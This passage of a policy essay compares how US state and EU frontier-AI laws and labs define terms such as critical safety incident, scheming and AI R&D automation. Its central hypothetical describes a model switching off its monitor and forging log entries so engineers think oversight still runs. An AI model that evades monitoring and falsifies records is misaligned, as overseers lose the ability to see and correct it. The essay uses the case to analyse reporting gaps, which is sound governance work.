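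A definition that broadens unnoticed can easily distort a trend. Suppose a company reports 10 safety incidents one year and 40 the next, but 35 of the 40 are distressing conversations of a kind it didn't previously count. By the original definition, incidents fell from 10 to 5. Fearnley and Habli want researchers and policymakers to be explicit about what they mean by safety. Dating each definition would also help, because readers could see when the company changed what it counted. A single official definition would keep the company's figures comparable, but it wouldn't stop everyone else from using the word more broadly.

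### Can researchers still pool their results?

If three studies find scheming in 30, 12 and 4 per cent of runs, but each defines the word differently, the average of about 15 per cent is meaningless. Strict pluralists about intelligence, as Oldenburg and colleagues describe them, accept this kind of limitation. They test each domain separately, refuse to combine the scores and regard comparisons between different kinds of system as a mistake. Oldenburg and colleagues also note the problem for safety, which is that people who can't assess a machine by measures that make sense to them will struggle to tell whether it is becoming dangerous.

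Most AI safety terms don't require anything so strict. Researchers can combine studies that use the same label, and if they share their transcripts, others can score old runs by a new definition. But a transcript in which someone told a model to deceive can't show what the model would have done unprompted. So the different definitions of "scheming" need different experiments as well as different scoring.

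Researchers could avoid this problem by including one standard condition for each definition alongside their other tests. Twenty studies of the same model, each with 100 runs per condition, would yield 2,000 comparable runs per condition, and researchers could keep their preferred definitions.

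## What happens to regulation when its definitions multiply?

A company that sells one model in several places has to obey every law that applies to it, even if the laws define the same words differently, whereas researchers who disagree about a definition can label their results with the one they used. Three US states have laws regulating the developers of the most advanced models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The EU regulates them through its AI Act. California's law is already in force, and the other two state laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

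### Four laws, two sets of definitions

The three states define their most important terms in almost the same words. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, has the same definition, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's but well below the American one.

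| | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| Risk | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real oversight, or evades control | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society |
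| Reportable incident | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows the risk has grown | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |

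CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current state law. This is true of the regimes as a whole, but state laws can require a report in cases where the EU doesn't.

### A model that switches off its monitor

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in all three states and in the EU. In March 2027, its engineers give the model a long programming job on the company's own servers. The model switches off the software that monitors it, writes false log entries so the engineers will think the monitor is still running, and works unsupervised for nine hours. It never leaves the company's servers, and nobody is hurt.

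The states recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm. The first is theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, and the second is loss of control, but both count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

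The false log entries look like a deceptive technique, but the last condition is harder to judge. The company must decide whether the episode shows a materially greater chance of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If its engineers thought the chance had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, its lawyers could argue either way, because none of the laws specifies how large an increase is material. Cybersecurity regulation has had a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and, four years later, still has no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

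If the company decides that the increase is material, it has the following duties.

| Law | Must it report? | To whom? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| New York | Yes | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
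| Illinois | Yes | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | Within 72 hours of learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| EU | Probably not, because it harmed nobody | No duty (serious incidents go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities) | No duty (for serious incidents, "without undue delay") |

Suppose the engineers find the false entries at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March and confirm on Friday what happened. If the entries are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, New York and Illinois must have their reports by 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the company is sure. California's deadline is 16 March if the company discovered the incident on Monday, or 20 March if it discovered it on Friday. If there had been an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would have required the company to tell a suitable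 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Now suppose the model switches off the monitor but doesn't touch the log, which stops. The model has still evaded its developer's control for nine hours, yet the company may not have to tell anybody. That depends on whether the model was "deceptive", a term that none of the state laws defines and that researchers disagree about. The engineers may well have believed that the monitor was running. A regulator who asks only whether the model's behaviour regularly creates such false beliefs might call this deception, while one who requires the model to misrepresent something it knows probably would not.

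The EU's rules leave a wider gap than the state laws in this case, but a narrower one in others. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models would require companies that have signed it to report within five days, whether or not anybody was hurt. Under the state laws, reporting would again depend on injury or deception. If a chatbot's medical advice led to one person's death, the EU would treat it as a serious incident, but it would probably fall outside all four kinds of incident in the state laws.

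### What does the mismatch cost?

The company in the example sends information to four offices in three states. This isn't very expensive, because the states ask for nearly the same facts and one analysis of the definition works for all of them. Registration adds more work. New York requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement at least every two years, Illinois requires it every year, and both states charge for it.

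The states allow companies to avoid this duplication, but only through federal law. California's reporting rules, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, say the state may designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting rules. A company that complies with that law then satisfies California's rules too. New York and Illinois have similar clauses, but Illinois accepts only a federal law that also requires independent audits. None of these clauses lets a company satisfy one state by reporting to another.

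Gaps between the definitions matter more than duplication. The model that stops its monitor without deceiving anybody may fall outside all four laws. A company can comply with all four without telling any government about an event that most people would want a safety regulator to know about.

Different rules may also tempt companies to move to the most lenient place, but moving wouldn't help a company whose model is on general sale. New York's law applies to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the company has its head office. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult. That seems more likely for a small service than for a leading model, since few developers would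 want to give up New York.

Before releasing a model, a company has more choice over which state laws apply. If the invented incident had happened two months earlier, with all the engineers and servers in Texas, New York's law wouldn't have applied. California's law and the reporting section of Illinois's have no such geographic limit, though either state might struggle to enforce its rules on work done entirely elsewhere. The period before release matters because a model is most likely to surprise its developer when it is new.

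Fourth, it becomes harder to know how often these incidents happen. California must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Suppose they list 12, 9 and 8 incidents for the same year. The true total could be anywhere from 12, if California's list includes all the others, to 29, if no incident appears twice. Readers can't tell, because the summaries leave out the details that would identify duplicates. New York's and Illinois's figures may also include incidents that companies reasonably believed had happened but later ruled out.

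The agencies could solve part of this problem themselves. All three laws allow them to share reports with other parts of government, so they could give each incident a shared ID number and publish a combined total. That total still wouldn't be comparable with the EU's, which would include the death from bad medical advice and leave out the false log.

### Which differences have a purpose?

Some of these differences exist because the laws have different aims. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights across many uses of AI, so it makes sense that it counts a single death or a breach of rights. The state laws are about catastrophes. Giving the EU and California one definition of harm would make their statistics easier to compare, but the definition wouldn't fit the purpose of at least one of their laws.

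New York's deadline was also a deliberate choice. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators insisted on 72 hours and a duty that also covered incidents reasonably believed to have happened. A state could reasonably prefer a shorter deadline for early warning or a longer one for accuracy.

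Other differences look accidental. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that California asks developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York asks how they "handle" them, and thinks the change may make no practical difference. Illinois doesn't count sharing a model as "deployment" if the main purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" it, while California and New York mention only developing and evaluating. Perhaps somebody wanted to protect academic research, but a researcher who studies a model is usually evaluating it anyway. One rough test is whether a legislator would defend the difference if a company complained about it. Legislators fought for the 72 hours, but they probably wouldn't defend the choice of "handle" over "approach".

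Summaries of a law can introduce further differences in definition. In Gluck's chart, loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death, injury "or loss of property", but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury. A company that relied on the chart would report an escaped model that had deleted a customer's files, while a company that relied on the statute would report it only if the model had also deceived its developer or done catastrophic damage.

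The tenfold difference between the American and European compute thresholds is harder to classify. CSIS traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A higher threshold suits laws aimed only at catastrophes, but the exact number seems to come more from that order than from any calculation of where catastrophic risk begins.

### How California's wording spread

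The AI safety bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had its own definitions. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes the compromise, which replaced much of the bill with California's language but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois adopted the same core definitions and added a yearly independent audit, compulsory for large developers starting in 2028.

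In July, two law firms described the effect of the Illinois law in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Both are partly right, because the states agree on what to regulate but not on everything developers must do. A company can decide once whether its model is a frontier model, but it still has to check each state's deadlines, audit requirements and registration rules.

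Federal proposals borrow from California too. The main one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it removes the injury requirement for loss of control and for unauthorised access to a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a writer who isn't a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, the company in the example would have to report the switched-off monitor even if the model had left the log alone.

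The bill also reuses a state term for a different group of companies. In the states, a "large frontier developer" has annual revenue above $500 million. In the federal bill, it has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years. A start-up that spends $2 billion on AI development and earns $60 million over that period would be large under the federal bill but not in any of the three states. Including such a company makes sense because it could train a very powerful model before it had many customers, but a new term would have made the change easier to notice.

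The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents it as a uniform standard that prevents a patchwork. Trahan has since released an outline, dated 19 November, that would override only weaker state laws and let stronger ones survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of November she hadn't released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes either, and they cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The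 New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A federal minimum would also create a new question of definition. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose the final federal law counted loss of control without injury but gave companies 15 days to report it. Illinois's law would then have a stricter deadline but a narrower definition. Somebody would have to choose between comparing the laws clause by clause and comparing them as a whole, which could give different answers.

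Industry often cites large figures when arguing for a single rulebook. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what would be gained by agreeing on a definition of "critical safety incident".

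### When everybody copies the same mistake

Copying a definition also copies its faults. New York's original bill would have counted a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could have covered the switched-off monitor whether or not the model deceived anybody. New York gave it up when it adopted California's definition, though the change made compliance simpler for companies.

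Many developers build on models that somebody else trained, and California's text doesn't make it entirely clear who is responsible for the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, addressed this. The original developer would not have been responsible for a version that an unconnected person made, and that person would have been covered only if their own version met the definition. The enacted law leaves these sentences out, so all three states now share the uncertainty.

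The compute threshold is the most widely copied part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier federal proposal that also uses 10²⁶ operations. If a dangerous model falls below that threshold because its developers found a more efficient way to train it, three state laws and both federal bills will all fail to cover it. The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. It lets officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, although it directs them to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower it.

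Letting states try different definitions should reduce this danger, and defenders of state laws emphasize such experimentation. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who calls the states "laboratories of democracy". CSIS uses the same image and finds that the most demanding proposals have failed while more modest ones that resemble industry practice have become law. This shows which bills can pass, but not which definitions identify the most dangerous incidents, and three states with the same definition can't provide evidence about that.

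The definitions in California, New York and Illinois match, and only the deadlines differ. But a company that has to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours will probably send California the same report on the same day, so nobody will learn whether waiting the 15 days California allows would have produced better information.

States could learn more if each kept the shared definition as a minimum and added its own category. New York, for example, might ask for reports of every loss of control and publish them separately from the incidents that all three states count. The shared figures would stay comparable, and after a few years other states could see whether the extra reports had revealed anything useful. New York's agency has rule-making power, and both New York and Illinois must recommend any needed changes in their yearly reports.

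### The precedent of endangered species

Conservation law has had a similar problem for decades. It protects species, but biologists disagree about what a species is. One well-known definition places two populations in the same species if they can interbreed. Another, the phylogenetic concept, defines a species as roughly the smallest group with a common ancestry and some inherited feature that sets it apart. This concept tends to divide one widespread species into several smaller ones.

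In *The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (2004), Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues collected studies of groups that biologists had classified both ways, and found that the phylogenetic concept gave 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. They estimated that recovering all the species then listed under the US Endangered Species Act would cost about $4.6 billion, and that widespread use of the phylogenetic concept could raise this to $7.6 billion.

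The $7.6 billion is closer to an illustration, whereas the 48 per cent is a finding about the groups in the sample. The rise from $4.6 billion is 65 per cent, but 48 per cent more species at the same average cost would bring the total only to about $6.8 billion. The rest could come from species that qualify as endangered only after a split leaves them with smaller populations. The sample may also exaggerate the effect, since biologists are more likely to re-examine a group if they already suspect that it contains several species. And the Act's own definition of "species" includes subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations, so the cost needn't change if biologists promote a subspecies that is already on the list.

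Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis argued in *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation* (2017) that this freedom to split and merge species was damaging conservation. They wanted a body under the International Union of Biological Sciences to govern how biologists decide what counts as a species. The following year, a large group of taxonomists led by Scott Thomson objected that each species is a scientific hypothesis, which new evidence can overturn, and that a committee with power over such hypotheses would restrict research. Their objection resembles the case against settling early on one definition of deception.

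The two sides then agreed on principles for a single authoritative list of the world's species, which Garnett, Christidis, Thomson and others published in 2020. Under these principles, the list must rest on science alone and must not limit academic freedom. The criteria for recognising a species may differ between groups of organisms. The list's managers must archive dated versions, so a law can refer to one edition while biologists go on arguing about the next.

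Regulators could use a dated list of AI incident types. A state could adopt the 2027 edition and decide which types companies must report and how quickly. If a later edition added loss of control without injury, the state's reporting requirements would change only when its legislature adopted that edition. Its agency could then publish incident counts under both editions for a year, so that nobody mistook the wider definition for a rise in dangerous behaviour.

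## How should one choose for a particular term?

A dated list of species lets the law use a fixed meaning while research continues. AI safety terms could combine stipulation, explication and pluralism in similar ways, but a combination that suits "frontier model" may not suit "scheming". The choice depends on what the term is for, who gains from a particular decision about whether it applies, how good the tests for it are and what happens when somebody misapplies it.

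### What decides between the responses

If a term triggers a duty, a payment or a deadline, the people it binds need to know in advance whether it applies to them. This favours stipulating one test, even a crude one. If a term mainly guides research, nobody needs a quick ruling, and a crude definition can hide what researchers are looking for, so explication or several labelled definitions will usually work better.

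The need to compare results also favours a single test. A regulator that wants to rank companies, or to follow one company for years, has to measure the same thing each time. Researchers who are still looking for the cause of a behaviour can use less consistent measures.

A term needs several measures if a lot of money depends on whether it applies. The more somebody gains from the verdict, the sooner gaming will make a published test stop measuring what it was meant to measure. The definition itself should still be fixed, because a company with a stake in the verdict would otherwise pick whichever reading suited it. Somebody without a stake should apply the definition.

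The choice also depends on how well researchers have validated the available tests. Adopting a well-validated test takes little effort. If people agree on the target concept but have no good test for it, they can keep several tests for now and drop those that do badly. If they don't agree on the target concept, more testing won't help until somebody defines it precisely.

The costs of the two kinds of error determine how sure a regulator has to be before it acts. Suppose that missing a dangerous system is r times as bad as burdening a harmless one, and that a system is dangerous with probability p. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × r, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p, so acting is better when

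$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability reaches about 5 per cent. If a miss is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent, so light and burdensome duties need separate thresholds. When both kinds of error are very harmful, a crude test should only start an examination.

A definition that is easy to change is safer to adopt early. Suppose a regulator thinks definition A has a 60 per cent chance of being better than definition B, and that a year of evidence will show which is better. Using the wrong definition costs 10 units a year, and requiring reports under both costs 4 units for the year. If the law can't change for five years, choosing A now has an expected cost of 20 units (0.4 × 50), so the regulator should keep both until the evidence is in. If the regulator can switch after a year for 1 unit, choosing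 A now has an expected cost of 4.4 units (0.4 × 11). That is close to the 4 units for keeping both, so the choice makes little difference.

### One arrangement that uses all three

Many terms both trigger legal duties and guide research. It is hard for a single definition to be stable for lawyers and open to correction for scientists. The alternative is to use separate definitions for law and research.

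Suppose an agency wants to regulate sales agents like the one that invented a shortage of tents. It first explicates deception, perhaps as a tendency, produced by training, to cause false beliefs in customers because this increases sales. It then stipulates that an agent must undergo a full examination if it makes false claims about stock in more than 5 per cent of 1,000 test chats. The agency openly calls this threshold a proxy, because an agent can exceed it without being deceptive.

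Researchers keep using several measures of deception, and the agency uses their results to check the trigger. Examining the agents above 5 per cent shows how many are false alarms. To find out what the trigger misses, the agency also has to examine a random sample of the agents below it, and that sample needs to be large. If the agency examines 20 agents from a large pool and none is deceptive, the true share could still be about 14 per cent, because a pool with that share would produce 20 clean results one time in 20. With 60 clean results, the share could still be 5 per cent.

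The law also names a body that can change the trigger, and sets a date by which that body must either change it or publish its reasons for keeping it. Without the date, an outdated number can stay in force because nobody has to defend it.

### The EU's presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU's AI Act already has much of this structure. Its target concept is "high-impact capabilities", and its trigger is the presumption above 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that figure or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties continue to apply.

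The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

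Designation exists for models like DeepSeek-R1, which used about a third of the threshold's compute. But in practice it is less reliable than the correction for wrongly covered models, because developers have reason to object when they think they are wrongly covered but no reason to report that the threshold missed them. The EU relies on its own officials and experts to notice missed models, and the Act doesn't require them to examine a random sample.

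The Act is right to make rebuttal difficult, because the evidence for it is usually a good result on a danger test, which gaming can produce. Suppose a quarter of the models above the threshold are dangerous, and 90 per cent of the harmless models and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones pass the test. A model that passes has a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous. If developers game the test so that 60 per cent of dangerous models pass, the chance rises to 18 per cent. Both figures are above the 5 per cent at which a light duty is worthwhile when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

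Revision is the weakest part of the EU's arrangement. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for deciding whether an amendment is necessary.

### What it costs and where it can fail

The combined arrangement takes a lot of work, because someone has to run the trigger test, maintain the research measures, examine systems that passed, and staff the body that revises the trigger. That work makes sense for a term that governs billions of dollars of investment, but a term that appears in a few papers a year needs only a clear label.

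It also makes the law less predictable, because a company below the trigger can't be sure it will stay exempt. The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by announcing which evidence could bring a company under the law and how much notice the company will get.

If the explication is wrong, all the research measures may agree with the trigger and still miss the danger. For instance, an agency that defined deception as making false statements would never count an AI agent that misleads customers with true ones. The measures can also share a weakness if they all depend on data the company supplies. Once a research measure can impose a duty on a company, the company has a reason to game that measure too.

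People may also forget that the trigger is a proxy, and labeling it as one only in the law does little to prevent this. A newspaper can easily describe a model above the EU's compute threshold as "dangerous", and a company can describe one below it as "safe".

### Has AI automated AI research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, models could become dangerous faster than people can test and control them. By December 2026, there were at least five definitions for judging how far this had gone.

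*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the broadest definition of "AI R&D automation": any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Companies met this definition some time ago.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research its model Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It didn't reach level 5, full autonomy, in any area.

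OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the lower "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher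 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September the company didn't consider the threshold met. On 10 November it told investors, in an amended share prospectus, that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases this judgment "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, Anthropic had published a technical document saying that its new Mythos 5.2 model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this assessment.

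| Definition | What it measures | Who judges | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's "AI R&D automation" | Whether AI speeds up AI research at all | No designated judge | Met |
| Anthropic's index | Share of research work that AI leads | Anthropic, with its own models giving the ratings | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Whether AI can do defined tasks lasting a few days | OpenAI | Reached (September) |
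| Anthropic's threshold | Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress | Anthropic | Met, based on a forecast (November) |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | A superhuman researcher or a fivefold pace | OpenAI | Not reached by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (June) |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the definitions measure what AI does and others what this achieves. One can't calculate the second from the first. Suppose the shares in Anthropic's index correspond to the human time that the work used to take. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads now takes no human time and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35. But Raj also reports that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. If people do the collaborative part three times as fast, the speed-up is about 3.2:

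$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.64}{3} + 0.10} \approx 3.2$$

The same index value is therefore compatible with a pace well below Anthropic's threshold and with one well above it.

OpenAI's figures have a similar gap. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments than before, but they had much more computing power to run them on.

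The definition of an intern leaves out how often the system has to succeed and how much help it may get. Somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", and human interns need help too. But a stricter reader could accept all of OpenAI's data and still conclude that the system was not yet an intern.

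Even if researchers work faster, progress doesn't speed up by the same factor. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls in October that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. An earlier estimate of 4 times had already met with scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that the true effect was as if everybody worked about 1.55 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred a higher number from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged, which was eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

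Computing power limits how much these gains matter. If, for illustration, progress grows with the square root of research labour while computing power stays fixed, researchers have to become four times as productive to double the pace of progress. Making them 1.55 times as productive would raise the pace by only about a quarter, and making them 12 times as productive would multiply it by about 3.5.

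METR measured the pace more directly, from benchmark scores. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the 1.9-fold acceleration mentioned earlier. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. Anthropic's estimates had risen from at least 1.5 in the document for its Opus 5.5 model to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, all within about six weeks of METR's report.

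It also matters whether the definition requires AI to be the cause. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Counting only that share of the extra 0.9 gives a pace of about 1.7. The comparison also needs a baseline, and Infobae reports METR's warning that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since.

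The forecast explains the most recent disagreement. Mythos 5.2 can fall short of the threshold while Anthropic expects to exceed it, based on its unreleased models and overall progress. Zinner concludes that both documents can be right. But "met" usually describes something that has happened, so a reader who saw only the prospectus headline would probably think a model had already doubled the pace.

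### Which definition should trigger what?

Nearly all the considerations apply to this term. Companies have made promises that take effect when it applies, and governments may want to attach duties to it. It also guides research. The public needs to be able to compare companies to know whether one is accelerating faster than another. Missing a real acceleration could be disastrous, but stopping a company by mistake would be very expensive. None of the tests has been validated much.

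A company about to sell shares gains if investors think its research is speeding up, while a company facing regulation gains if officials think it isn't. Errors in companies' own measurements may therefore go in either direction, which makes it more important that someone outside the company does the measuring.

A good target concept would be the factor by which AI speeds up capability progress, compared with what the same company could do with the same people and computing power but without AI. This is close to what people worry about, because it determines how much less time they have to prepare for each new model. It also covers acceleration that happens long before anybody loses their job. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind because it couldn't easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from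 automated R&D" section* objected that progress could speed up before AI could automate those jobs.

Nobody can observe this factor directly, so the trigger has to be a proxy. The best one available is the pace at which models, including unreleased ones, improve on a fixed set of benchmarks. An outside evaluator can calculate it, as METR has shown. Anthropic's index would be a worse trigger, since the company's own models assign the ratings and managers could change the result by dividing the work into tasks differently. "Research intern" would also be worse, because it has no pass mark.

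The formula for error costs suggests where to put the line. METR's 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds roughly to a bell curve for the logarithm of the pace, with a standard deviation of 0.16. For a light duty with a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once there is about a 5 per cent chance that the pace has doubled. That happens when the estimate reaches

$$2 \times e^{-1.67 \times 0.16} \approx 1.5$$

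About 5 per cent of a bell curve is more than 1.67 standard deviations above the middle. A measured pace of 1.5 would oblige a company to notify the regulator, give outside evaluators access to its unreleased models and report how it oversees its agents. A company could also trigger these duties by announcing that it expects to double its pace, as Anthropic has, but a reassuring forecast wouldn't exempt it. Measured pace lags behind events, so it makes sense to accept forecasts only when they would trigger the duties.

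On METR's figures, Anthropic is clearly above this line. The result is less clear for a burdensome duty, such as holding back the company's most capable models from research until it has better safeguards. If such a duty requires a 33 per cent chance that the pace has doubled, the estimate of 1.9 is just enough, because it implies a chance of about 37 per cent. But if only AI's contribution counts, the estimate of 1.7 implies about 17 per cent, and the duty doesn't apply. These probabilities are rough, and they leave out the uncertainty about AI's share. In this example, the choice of definition determines whether the duty applies, and mistakes about duties this burdensome are the most serious.

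For this reason, an expensive duty shouldn't depend on any of these numbers alone. The regulator should decide case by case, using the target concept and all the research measures it can get. This decision should be separate from the decision to issue an early warning, because an early warning that works properly will sometimes come before there is much danger. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

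The research measures should include oversight as well as speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital, and how often AI systems subvert the people supervising them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to cover oversight. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A rate this low could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions, so evaluators would also have to plant some and count how many it catches.

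Other companies would have to measure the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Epoch AI's list of research tasks, but OpenAI counts how much text its agents produce for each kind of task, while Anthropic rates how independently its own agents work. If each company also reported the other's measure, readers could at least see whether the two measures rise together.

The body in charge needs better access than METR had, or at least more freedom to use what it sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so make the risks worse. This is a fair argument against publication, but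 it doesn't rule out showing the evidence to a public agency that keeps it confidential. The agency could hire evaluators such as METR, check their reasoning and publish the verdict.

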